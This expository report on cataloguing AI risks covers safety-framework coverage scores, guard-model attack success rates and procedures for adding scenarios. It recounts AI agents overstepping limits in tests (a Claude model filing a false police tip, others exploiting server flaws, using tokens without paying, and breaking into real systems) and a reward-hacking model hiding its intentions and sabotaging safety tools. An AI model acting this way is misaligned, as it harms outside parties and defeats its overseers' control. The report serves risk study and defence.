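The formula for joint failure applies to the second question, whereas a deployer mostly cares about the third, and answering one question doesn't answer the others. When the researchers attacked the assembled stack, more attacks got through than they had predicted from their separate measurements, in every case where the data were good enough to tell. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests rather than the predicted 60%, so stacking raises the safety tax too. Nearly all the protection came from the guard model, which cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. However, it let through 19% of attacks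 of a different kind, which used a thirtieth of the effort.

These two studies cover filters around a model, and Dung and Mai's techniques mostly change the model itself. The closest thing to measured cells for training methods comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to find training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, and scored each method on several tests of the failure by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

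share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model resists 40% of attempts to make it lie before training and 70% after, the method closes half the gap to 100%. The agents then took the geometric mean over the tests, so a method that fails to improve the result on even one test scores zero. Numbers like these would be more informative than ticks if researchers tried every technique on every failure. They would also need more than one test per cell, because methods the agents developed against a single test didn't generalize. In this study, deception means a model saying something it knows to be false under pressure, which is much easier to test for than a model hiding its goals from its developers.

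Researchers could measure a correlation for Dung and Mai's techniques by creating the failure on purpose. They might train many copies of a small model to sabotage safety tests whenever nobody seems to be watching, then treat some copies with RLHF, some with representation engineering and some with both, and put all of them in the same situations. Using several copies per treatment would let researchers measure how closely two runs of a single technique agree, and untreated copies would let them identify which situations provoke sabotage most easily. They would need the copies with both treatments because one technique may undo the other's effect. The result would still apply only to planted sabotage in small models. For conditions such as extreme capability, researchers will have to fill in the cells by judgement until such systems exist.

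An intelligent opponent makes any measured correlation between safeguard failures less reliable, because it can look for the cases that defeat every safeguard. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an early argument for stacking many techniques, acknowledges that a powerful misaligned AI might break all of them at once, which would push the correlation to 1. It answers that the AI wouldn't know exactly which defences it faced. This assumption may not hold inside an AI company, since coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards in the typical arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed.

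## Measuring how much of a risk list a safety framework covers

The rows of a coverage matrix can be documents instead of techniques. Researchers compare company safety frameworks, security standards and laws this way. They choose a list of risks and decide what a document must contain to count as addressing one. Raters then read each document and score it against every risk, and the researchers combine the scores into a percentage or an average.

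How much of a risk list a framework covers can depend on what counts as addressing a risk. Suppose the list includes the flawed successor test, and a company's framework contains the sentence "We will study how AI agents might introduce errors into our safety tests." A rater who accepts any mention of the risk will mark it as covered, but one who requires a safeguard won't, because a plan to study a danger doesn't prevent it.

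### What OpenAI's framework requires

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. They borrowed a scheme from research on how designed objects invite or prevent actions, in which nobody can get around a demand but people can decline a request. They use the neutral term "allow" for risks that the framework leaves aside, since nothing in the text stops OpenAI from evaluating them.

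| Strongest provision | Subdomains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | None | 0 |
| Requests some evaluation | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities; governance failure | 3 |
| Requests some research | Misalignment; lack of capability or robustness; competitive dynamics | 3 |
| Allows evaluation | All the others | 18 |

OpenAI's coverage of the list is therefore 0%, 12.5% or 25%, depending on whether a rater requires a demand, a request for evaluation or a request for research. Even 12.5% overstates the coverage, because the evaluations address only part of each subdomain. Under weapons and cyberattacks, for example, OpenAI evaluates whether its models help with biological and chemical weapons but only researches the nuclear and radiological risks, and the framework omits autonomous weapons.

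The entry for competitive dynamics shows why a rater has to read what a provision does. It refers to the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A rater who only counted mentions would credit OpenAI with addressing the risk, even though the clause allows weaker safeguards.

The zero in the top row is less informative than it looks. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework demands nothing because OpenAI's chief executive can reject or bypass the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By the second reasoning, no voluntary policy could contain a demand, so strict and lax policies would both score zero. The law may also turn some requests into demands, because California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

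They also find that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a medium capability for severe harm, which they infer from OpenAI dropping the "low" and "medium" levels. But OpenAI had already released its o1 model with medium ratings for biological and chemical threats and for persuasion. Dropping the label therefore probably changed little, and "allows" would be a fairer word than "encourages".

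The count of three is also a poor measure of how much danger OpenAI's framework covers. Two of the three subdomains (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) had the highest chances of catastrophe in the Delphi survey, but the framework doesn't prioritize power centralization, which came third. The count leaves out some risks that OpenAI tests for outside the framework. Coggins and colleagues note that the company's evaluation of its o3 and o4-mini models included bias, hallucinations and deception.

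### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks on a much longer list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. In these systems, several AI agents share tools, memory and tasks, so an attacker who corrupts one agent may reach the others through it. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. They count a threat as covered if the framework scores at least 2 on it.

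| Framework | Scores of 2 or 3 | Scores of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Security Initiative (OWASP, a software security non-profit) | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| Generative AI toolkit (US Department of Defense) | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD (a framework for AI agents) | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP's initiative leads on both measures, but it offers a direct mitigation for only 28 of the 193 threats. ATLAS moves from fourth place to second if only direct mitigations count. A company that wants instructions could reasonably choose a different framework from one that wants a checklist of topics.

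The claim in the study's abstract that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category" can't be true under the study's own definition. The threats fall into nine categories, and a framework's overall coverage is the average of its coverage in each, weighted by category size. If OWASP covers 65.3% of the whole list, it must cover at least 65.3% of some category.

The category averages confirm this. If c is the share of threats that score 2 or 3, and d is the share that score 3, then

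average score = 1 + c + d

Since d can't be larger than c, c must be at least (average − 1)/2. OWASP averages 2.16 on threats to agents' identity and the origin of their data, so it covers at least 58% of those threats. By the same calculation, at least one framework covers most of the threats in six of the nine categories.

A caption in the study makes a different claim, that no category gets meaningful coverage from most frameworks. This may be what the abstract was meant to say, and it is closer to the data. Averaged over all 16 frameworks, the categories score between 1.23 and 1.58. But a category that averages 1.58 could have as many as 58% of its scores at 2 or higher, so the averages alone don't establish the caption's claim either.

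### How the list of threats was made

Nguyen and colleagues began with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They had a generative AI model search it part by part for threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional, certified in agentic AI by the chipmaker NVIDIA, then checked whether the candidates were technically sound, specific to multi-agent systems and different from known risks. The 193 items the researchers scored are broader headings, many of which group several related threats.

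This is a quick way to get ideas, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret. The model had to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including in publications by NIST, the US standards agency. The list therefore deliberately leaves out much of what the older frameworks cover. Their low scores mean that they cover few of the new threats, not that they are poor frameworks overall.

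Another problem is that an uncovered item may not be a flaw in the frameworks. Of the five items that no framework covers, three concern two planning algorithms that some agents use, and a fourth is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks". No framework can offer a specific mitigation for "other" risks. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the threats are plausible attacks, not necessarily observed ones. A framework may omit some of them because its writers considered them unlikely.

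A second reviewer would have helped, because one person's approval doesn't show whether other experts would keep the same threats. The choice of threats can't easily explain the gap between OWASP's 65.3% and the 6.2% of the lowest-scoring framework, a set of US military guidelines on responsible AI, but it could easily explain the gap of three percentage points between first and second place.

People who choose the list can also unintentionally favour their own work. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares Cisco's framework with four alternatives on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" on all seven, and none of the others gets more than one. But several of the dimensions, such as covering the whole life of a system and several types of data, are also principles Cisco used to design its framework.

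In that table, ATLAS gets a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, but Nguyen and colleagues gave it the highest score of all 16 frameworks for attacks that exploit trust between agents. ATLAS may have changed between the two studies, which appeared about three months apart, but the raters also asked different questions.

Broad categories make high coverage easier still, since a single catch-all category would cover every incident. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, reports that a new taxonomy with nine domains could classify all 133 AI incidents in a sample, with 81 under "Misuse" and 36 under "Unreliable Outputs".

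### How splitting one risk changes the score

Suppose a list contains five risks: pathogens, cyberattacks, rigged safety tests, fraud, and loss of privacy. Framework X addresses the first three, and framework Y addresses the last two. An editor then splits loss of privacy into five items: loss through training data, logs, shared memory, stolen passwords, and guesses about a person's habits. Y addresses all five new items.

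| List | Framework X | Framework Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original five items | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| After the split | 3 of 9 (33%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

The order has reversed, although neither the frameworks nor the dangers have changed. The same effect occurs in real lists. Nguyen and colleagues list 34 items for data leakage and seven for injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Data leakage therefore counts almost five times as much towards a framework's total. In the MIT taxonomy, cyberattacks and weapons share a subdomain. If MIT separated them, OpenAI's count would rise from 3 of 24 to 4 of 25.

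Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, would prevent this distortion, leaving X at 60% and Y at 40%. But the result would then depend on how the categories are drawn and scored. A table in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) gives each category the best match that any of its subcategories has with a framework. Under that rule, a framework that addressed only leaks from logs would get a full score for privacy, whereas an average would give it 20%.

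Another option is to weight each item by its expected harm. Of the three scenarios used earlier, the terrorists' pathogen accounts for 5,000 of 5,220 expected deaths a year. A framework that addressed only the pathogen would cover a third of the scenarios but 96% of the expected deaths. This is closer to what most readers want to know, but it depends on the same uncertain probabilities as before. Publishing the score for every item is probably best, so that readers can apply their own weights.

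### How far raters agree

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on this. They searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which of the 24 MIT risks each company acknowledges. A language model, GPT-5.2, first marked whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, then identified which ones. For comparison, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages.

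For the first question, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would agree on 50% of passages by chance and actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.6. The measure for the second question was Jaccard similarity, the number of risks both raters named divided by the number at least one of them named. If one rater names fraud and privacy, and the other names fraud and discrimination, the similarity is 1/3.

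| Pair of raters | Is there any risk? (κ) | Which risks? (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.43 to 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Model and person | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.51 to 0.76 |

When two people read the same short passage, on average they both named only about half to two-thirds of the risks that either of them named. The model did at least as well as a second person, but Saeri and colleagues still had a human reviewer decide whether each company acknowledged each risk. Judging whether a long framework gives "moderate" or "direct" protection is probably harder, and neither Coggins and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues describe a test of agreement for their scores.

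Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. That gap is too wide to be rater error, but the choice of documents may explain part of it. The researchers excluded model cards, which are reports that developers publish about individual models. Several leading developers were also missing because they weren't listed on a stock exchange.

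A model can also make the same mistake thousands of times. MIT and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score more than 950 laws and other governance documents against the MIT taxonomy. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that they chose it by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository later warned that the model tends to overstate coverage in texts that contain language about governance. A note on the repository's *AI Governance Map* adds that the model applied the category "governance failure" incorrectly, so the high ranking it gave that risk was unusable. A law that creates a regulator is about governance, but it doesn't address the risk that the regulator will fail.

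*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares AI threats with insurers' documents, offers a better procedure for a smaller matrix. Three people separately coded every cell from the same evidence and rules. They then discussed the cells they disagreed on and chose the more cautious code for any they still couldn't settle.

### Attention is not protection

The strongest study of governance documents, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), separates how often documents mention a risk from how thoroughly they treat it. It examines 684 US federal documents using Claude's scores from the MIT project. A document gets a 2 for mentioning a risk briefly and a 3 for "good coverage", which means clear governance measures, typically in a paragraph or more. Under the scoring rules, describing a governance structure doesn't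 count as covering governance failure.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Share with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11% |

More than twice as many documents mention competitive dynamics as mention weapons and cyberattacks, but more documents treat weapons and cyberattacks in detail. No document mentions AI welfare and rights. For each of the other 23 risks, most documents that mention it don't reach good coverage.

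Hung and colleagues note that they measured attention, and that extensive coverage doesn't guarantee effective governance. Their collection includes bills that Congress never passed, which have no legal force, and leaves out most general laws that also apply to AI. Experts in the Delphi survey considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any of the seven risk domains mention finance. Banks already follow many rules that don't mention AI, so this gap doesn't prove that finance lacks protection, but it is a reason to check those rules.

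The same caution applies to ratings that compare companies with governments. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, gives Anthropic's safety policy 2.3 for alignment and control and 2.3 for security and conflict, and gives the EU AI Act 1.3 and 0.5. The post concludes that voluntary commitments outperform the law on these risks. The commitments do contain more about these risks, but Anthropic can rewrite its policy, while companies that fall under the Act have to obey it. The company documents are also narrow, since Anthropic's scores 0.3 on economic and systemic risks and Google DeepMind's scores 0.

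Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers matters that bear more directly on what a company will do than risk coverage does. It credits Meta with publishing more detail about risk identification and threat modelling, which would raise a coverage score, but advises Meta to make its thresholds measurable. For another company, the index notes that it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Which body has that power could matter more in an emergency than whether the framework covers ten more risks.

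But even a binding rule with a clear threshold can require a safeguard that doesn't work. Suppose one company's framework requires staff to review every grading script before a release. The framework would get a 3 for the flawed successor test, even if hurried reviewers missed most flaws. A second company might have its staff write all the scripts but never mention this in its framework, which would get a 1. To find out which company is safer, someone would have to plant flawed scripts at both and count how many reach a release decision.

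## Adding a scenario to an existing list

Lists of risks become incomplete as AI systems gain new abilities and people put them to new uses. Someone adding a scenario might repeat a listed danger under a different name, or file a new one under an existing heading where nobody will look for it. The following procedure helps prevent both mistakes.

1. Find a candidate in an incident, an experiment or an argument.
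2. Decide whether it is a new scenario, a variant of an existing entry, or more evidence for one.
3. State its assumptions, as in the entry for the flawed successor test (FST-1).
4. Link it to entries that share its steps or safeguards.
5. Grade the evidence for each assumption separately.
6. Give it a provisional priority and name the rule behind that priority.
7. Date it and set a date for review.
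8. Write down what would justify removing it.

Step 2 is the hardest. It helps to ask whether the safeguards in an existing entry would also stop the candidate. If they would, and the assumptions match, the candidate is more evidence for that entry. If one assumption differs and calls for different safeguards, the candidate is a variant, like FST-1a and FST-1b. If the existing safeguards would do nothing against the candidate, it needs its own entry.

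For example, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes case studies of AI agents that act on their own motives against a user's instructions. Some of these agents try to shape an evaluation, which is already a step in FST-1b, so those cases would go into that entry as evidence. The case studies are meant to give abstract threat models "concrete anchor points", because developers can measure a specific act such as altering a record or hiding a code change.

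Three grades are probably enough for step 5: argued, demonstrated in an experiment, and observed in the world. The editor should also note who made the observation. A candidate supported only by an argument can be added with that label or held on a separate list, much as OpenAI keeps its Research Categories.

### How existing catalogues take additions

Anyone can propose a document for the MIT repository through a form on its website. Slattery and colleagues also email authors whose documents they have newly included and ask experts they meet for suggestions. They screen the proposals about every three months. Between May 2024 and March 2025 they received 44 and accepted 22. One reviewer codes each new risk.

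But a risk can enter the repository only through a document that proposes a broad classification of AI risks. The team excludes documents that cover only one category of risk, so a newly discovered danger can't be added until someone includes it in a broader classification. Nobody has to decide whether a risk is new, because each source's version gets its own row. When the team coded the 1,612 risks by cause, it found that 135 had too little information to code and 87 didn't meet its definition of a risk, but the total still includes them.

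MITRE ATLAS relies on attacks that people have carried out or demonstrated. Its editors can check that an attack works and don't have to judge speculation, but they can't add a danger supported only by argument until someone demonstrates it. Cisco's framework has a looser rule. Chang and colleagues plan to update it when new threats emerge or when "previously theoretical threats materialize". They give identifiers to 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, but don't count the exact procedures attackers use, because these change too quickly. That seems sensible. The identifiers are less well designed, because each technique's number begins with the number of its main objective. If the editors later decide that a technique mainly serves another objective, they must either change its identifier or leave it misleading.

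Incident databases have the lowest bar for entry, since an event only has to have happened or nearly happened. The AI Incident Database has over 3,000 cases, according to Slattery and colleagues. The OECD's monitor labels each event an incident or a hazard and adds an AI-written summary. These records are good sources of candidate scenarios, but they need checking. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a record dated 1 September, describes break-ins at three organisations between April and July. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

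The AI x-risk cheat sheet is a public spreadsheet with a row for each published account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Its columns cover the type of misalignment, its technical and social causes, the capabilities the AI needs, the timing, the severity, and how events would unfold, including whether there would be warning shots.

The sheet is for testing a proposed solution. The user finds the rows for scenarios the solution might prevent, picks the columns it would change, and judges how much each scenario improves. For example, building only AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own would help against Carlsmith's scenario, which depends on systems that plan. But it would do little against one of Christiano's scenarios, in which people use AI to pursue measurable targets that are poor substitutes for what they want.

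Readers can't change the sheet's text, so they propose new values in comments, keeping each thread to one topic. They colour the cell yellow or orange for a minor change, or red if the current value would mislead an experienced reader. Magenta marks a proposed new column. A dash means the account's author doesn't address the question, while a blank means the editor hasn't found an answer yet. Other catalogues should copy this distinction because it lets readers see where work remains. The system's weakness is that someone has to process the comments and fill the blanks, and one of the eight rows contains only a title.

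### A worked addition: a safety test that reaches real people

In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

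This is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's website, so it exploited a flaw in the server and ran commands there. In a third, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. The third case happened during a researcher's statistics project, so it belongs in an entry about agents at work, not one about tests.

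The existing catalogues would treat the false tip very differently:

| Catalogue | Would it take the false tip? |
|---|---|
| MIT repository | Only after someone includes this kind of harm in a broad classification |
| MITRE ATLAS | No, because nobody attacked the AI system |
| Incident databases | Yes, as a single event |
| AI x-risk cheat sheet | No, because nothing existential was at stake |

The closest existing entry in a catalogue of scenarios might be FST-1, in which a safety test gives a wrong result and people suffer after the release. In the Haiku scenario, the test itself does the harm, even if its result is correct, and having staff write the grading script would not have stopped the tip. Another near match is the story in which an AI escapes from confinement, but Haiku did not need to escape because the test gave it web access. The scenario is therefore new, at least for a catalogue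 that contains only those two.

The scenario needs two variants, depending on whether testers leave the agent connected to the internet by mistake or deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Testers can prevent this mistake by checking that the connection is off. When they leave it on deliberately, as they did for the false tip, they have to limit what the agent can send.

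Here is the entry:

| Part | LAT-1: live-access test |
|---|---|
| Starting condition | An AI agent takes a test while connected to real websites or networks |
| Variants | LAT-1a: the connection is a mistake. LAT-1b: testers allow it on purpose |
| Assumption 1 | The agent can send data or commands, not just read pages |
| Assumption 2 | The instructions and technical controls leave a harmful action open, or the agent gets around them |
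| Assumption 3 | Nobody stops the action in time |
| Assumption 4 | The action seriously harms someone outside the test |
| Evidence | Assumptions 1 to 3: observed. Assumption 4: argued, since no known case caused serious harm |
| Warning signs | Unexpected outside addresses in the logs; complaints from website owners |
| Safeguards | Copies of websites instead of real ones; a filter that blocks submissions; monitoring during the test |
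| Related entries | FST-1; agents that work around restrictions in ordinary use |
| Provisional priority | High by harm averted per dollar; uncertain by expected harm |
| Dates | Added December 2026; review by June 2027 |
| Remove if | Outside auditors find for a full year that agents under test can't reach real systems |

The evidence for the false tip is unusually good. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. For most of the other cases, Anthropic's account is the only evidence, because the company didn't name the organisations. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company also didn't publish how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs.

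In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 35%. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary tests, because AISI invited the model to attack things and the test ran without the usual cyber safeguards. It does show that the scenario can occur outside Anthropic's own tests. The scenario has also occurred with another company's model. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a security test in May.

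Assumption 3 deserves the most attention. Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police at least nine days after that. An agent that had deleted hospital records instead would have done its damage long before anyone noticed. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also built a tool that blocked every case Anthropic described, but this is weak evidence that the tool works, because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it ran the trial. Turning off internet access makes tests of real-world tasks less realistic, but it is cheap and effective, so the entry gets a high priority by harm averted per dollar even though the harm so far has been minor.

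### An entry that kept changing

Emergent misalignment shows how quickly an entry can go out of date. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training models to write insecure code made them behave badly in general. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data said the insecure code was for a computer security class. A first version of the entry would therefore list, as its starting condition, training data in which a model harms unsuspecting users.

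By October 2025, emergent misalignment was one of the seven failure modes on Dung and Mai's list. They left out failure modes that affect only one family of techniques, such as the possibility that debaters can persuade people of falsehoods as easily as truths. Restricting the list this way makes sense for finding shared weaknesses, but a company that relies on debate would also need the ones specific to debate.

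The next change came a month later. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment that used real coding environments from Claude's development. The model learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. It then began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though no one had trained it to do so. So the starting condition no longer required harmful examples in the training data. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues' *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

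| Date | Change to the entry |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Add the entry. Evidence: demonstrated. Safeguard: screen the training data |
| October 2025 | Link it to the alignment techniques it could defeat |
| November 2025 | Widen the starting condition to include flawed rewards. Link it to FST-1b, because the model sabotaged safety tools |
| October 2026 | Downgrade screening from a sufficient safeguard to a partial one. Add tests of the trained model's behaviour |

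The last finding also justifies splitting the entry into accidental and deliberate versions. Screening may still catch most harmful data that gets into a training set by accident, but someone who wants to misalign a model can keep revising the data until it passes. The deliberate version therefore needs other safeguards, such as control over who can supply training data. Simply adding the new paper to the old entry's references would have left screening as the recommended safeguard for both versions.

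### Merging, splitting and retiring entries

An editor should split an entry when a safeguard works for one part of it but not another, and merge two entries when their assumptions and safeguards are the same. For example, Anthropic's October report groups the models' actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In all but the form category, the agent met an obstacle and worked around it, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Training agents to stop and report when they can't complete a task could reduce all three of these. It would not have prevented the false tip submitted through a form, because the model met no obstacle there. A catalogue organised by safeguard would therefore have two entries, one for the three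 kinds of persistence and one for sensitive forms.

Merging or splitting scenarios changes the number of entries, and therefore every coverage percentage calculated from the list. The editor should number each version of the list and keep the old identifiers, with a note pointing to the new entry.

An entry is ready to retire when one of its assumptions has stopped being true and is likely to stay false. A year without an incident isn't enough, because a scenario with a 10% yearly chance has a 90% chance of not happening in any given year. LAT-1b isn't ready to retire. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, but Anthropic's suspension lasts only until it has confirmed that its monitoring works, and other developers may not have followed. Removing an entry too early is usually a worse mistake than keeping it too long, since readers lose a few minutes to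 a stale entry but may omit a safeguard if an entry is missing. A retired entry should go into an archive with the reason for its removal, so that someone can restore it if the assumption becomes true again.

### How to tell when a list is nearly complete

Editors can't count the scenarios they have missed, but they can estimate the number. Ecologists have a method for counting fish in a lake that works for lists too. Two teams write lists independently, and the editor checks how many scenarios are on both. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ scenarios, and m of them are the same, the total is roughly

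N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30. If 24 are the same, the estimated total is 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. If only 12 are the same, the estimated total is 100 and about 42 are missing. The method assumes that a scenario on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. Teams that have read the same papers will share more scenarios than this assumption predicts, so the estimate will be too low.

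For a stream of incidents, an editor can use a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total cases seen

If a database contains 200 cases and 12 kinds of case have occurred only once, about 6% of new cases should be of a kind not yet on the list. This estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a new generation of models could make it obsolete.

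Slattery and colleagues used software to rank 17,288 records by likely relevance, then read the titles and abstracts of 7,945. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row, which is a weak test by itself. If 5% of the unread records, or 467, were relevant, a random 50 would still contain none about 8% of the time. The true number is probably much lower, because the software put the most promising records first. But stopping after the database search would have missed 22 of the original 43 documents, which the team found by following citations and asking experts.

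The team also tested the search on four papers it already knew were relevant. The software's first ranking method placed one of them thousands of records down the list. After the team switched methods, that paper appeared within the first two records. Anthropic's search for incidents had a similar problem. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three break-ins, but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed that set only while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth break-in in it.

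Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The scan found all four known break-ins and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show reliably how many the scan misses. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could better estimate the share it catches by planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents in the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

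## Errors that come from relying on the list

A list can mislead people even when every entry is accurate. They may consider the entries one at a time, assume nothing is missing, or keep using a ranking after the facts have changed. Remedies exist for most of these errors, but researchers have tested only a few.

### Harms that combine

Analysts usually estimate the harm in one entry as if everything else were working normally. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how this could go badly wrong. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and the model makes three claims:

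- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
- Together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

To support the second claim, Bales argues that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies can use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people can buy protection from many harms, so those with the most power may have little reason to act. Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

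In a hypothetical country, hospitals have 10,000 free beds. Criminals use AI to attack hospital networks, which puts 6,000 of these beds out of use. AI-written rumours lead people to skip a vaccine, and 5,000 of those people need a bed. A faulty AI system at a waterworks lets contaminated water through, and 7,000 people need a bed. Suppose everyone who gets a bed survives, and one in four of those who need a bed but don't get one dies.

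| Events at the same time | Beds short | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Any one event | 0 | 0 |
| Attack and rumours | 1,000 | 250 |
| Rumours and bad water | 2,000 | 500 |
| Attack and bad water | 3,000 | 750 |
| All three | 8,000 | 2,000 |

If the threshold for a catastrophe is 1,000 deaths, each of the three events is below it, and so is every pair. The three separate estimates add up to zero deaths.

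Analysts can't check every combination on a long list. The 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy make 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. A more practical method would be to record in each entry which shared resources the scenario uses up, such as hospital beds, emergency crews or public trust, and then add up the demand on each.

Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests, and be unable to take control back. AI systems could also seize power more easily because they already hold much of it and a weakened society is slow to respond. The model starts from a world in which many people and institutions share power, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has insatiable goals. So someone who rejects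 Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI can still take the first two routes seriously.

Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to explore, and gives no probabilities. Interactions can also reduce harm: a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents. The model is therefore a reason to look for interactions, but it doesn't justify raising every estimate.

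Company safety frameworks can have the same gap. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". This misses cases where several models could each stay below the threshold but exceed it together, and cases where a model could contribute indirectly, for instance by setting off an arms race. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but warns against relying on simulations alone. Bales suggests working against concentrated power and protecting society's ability to respond. These remedies, like the count of shared resources, are only proposals.

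### What teams miss

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, provides some of the clearest evidence on how many threats analysts overlook. Ten teams, 41 students in all, applied Microsoft's STRIDE checklist to the design of a digital newspaper system. Two security experts decided which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied to the system and marked each team's report against them.

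| | Correct threats | Missed threats | Wrong threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 |
| Team with the most correct | 53 | 2 | 15 |
| Team with the fewest correct | 8 | 52 | 7 |

On average, 81% of what a student team reported was correct, but the team found only 36% of the threats. Teams that spent longer didn't find more, and the students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. In a third year, four more teams analysed a version with some security features and found 31% of the threats.

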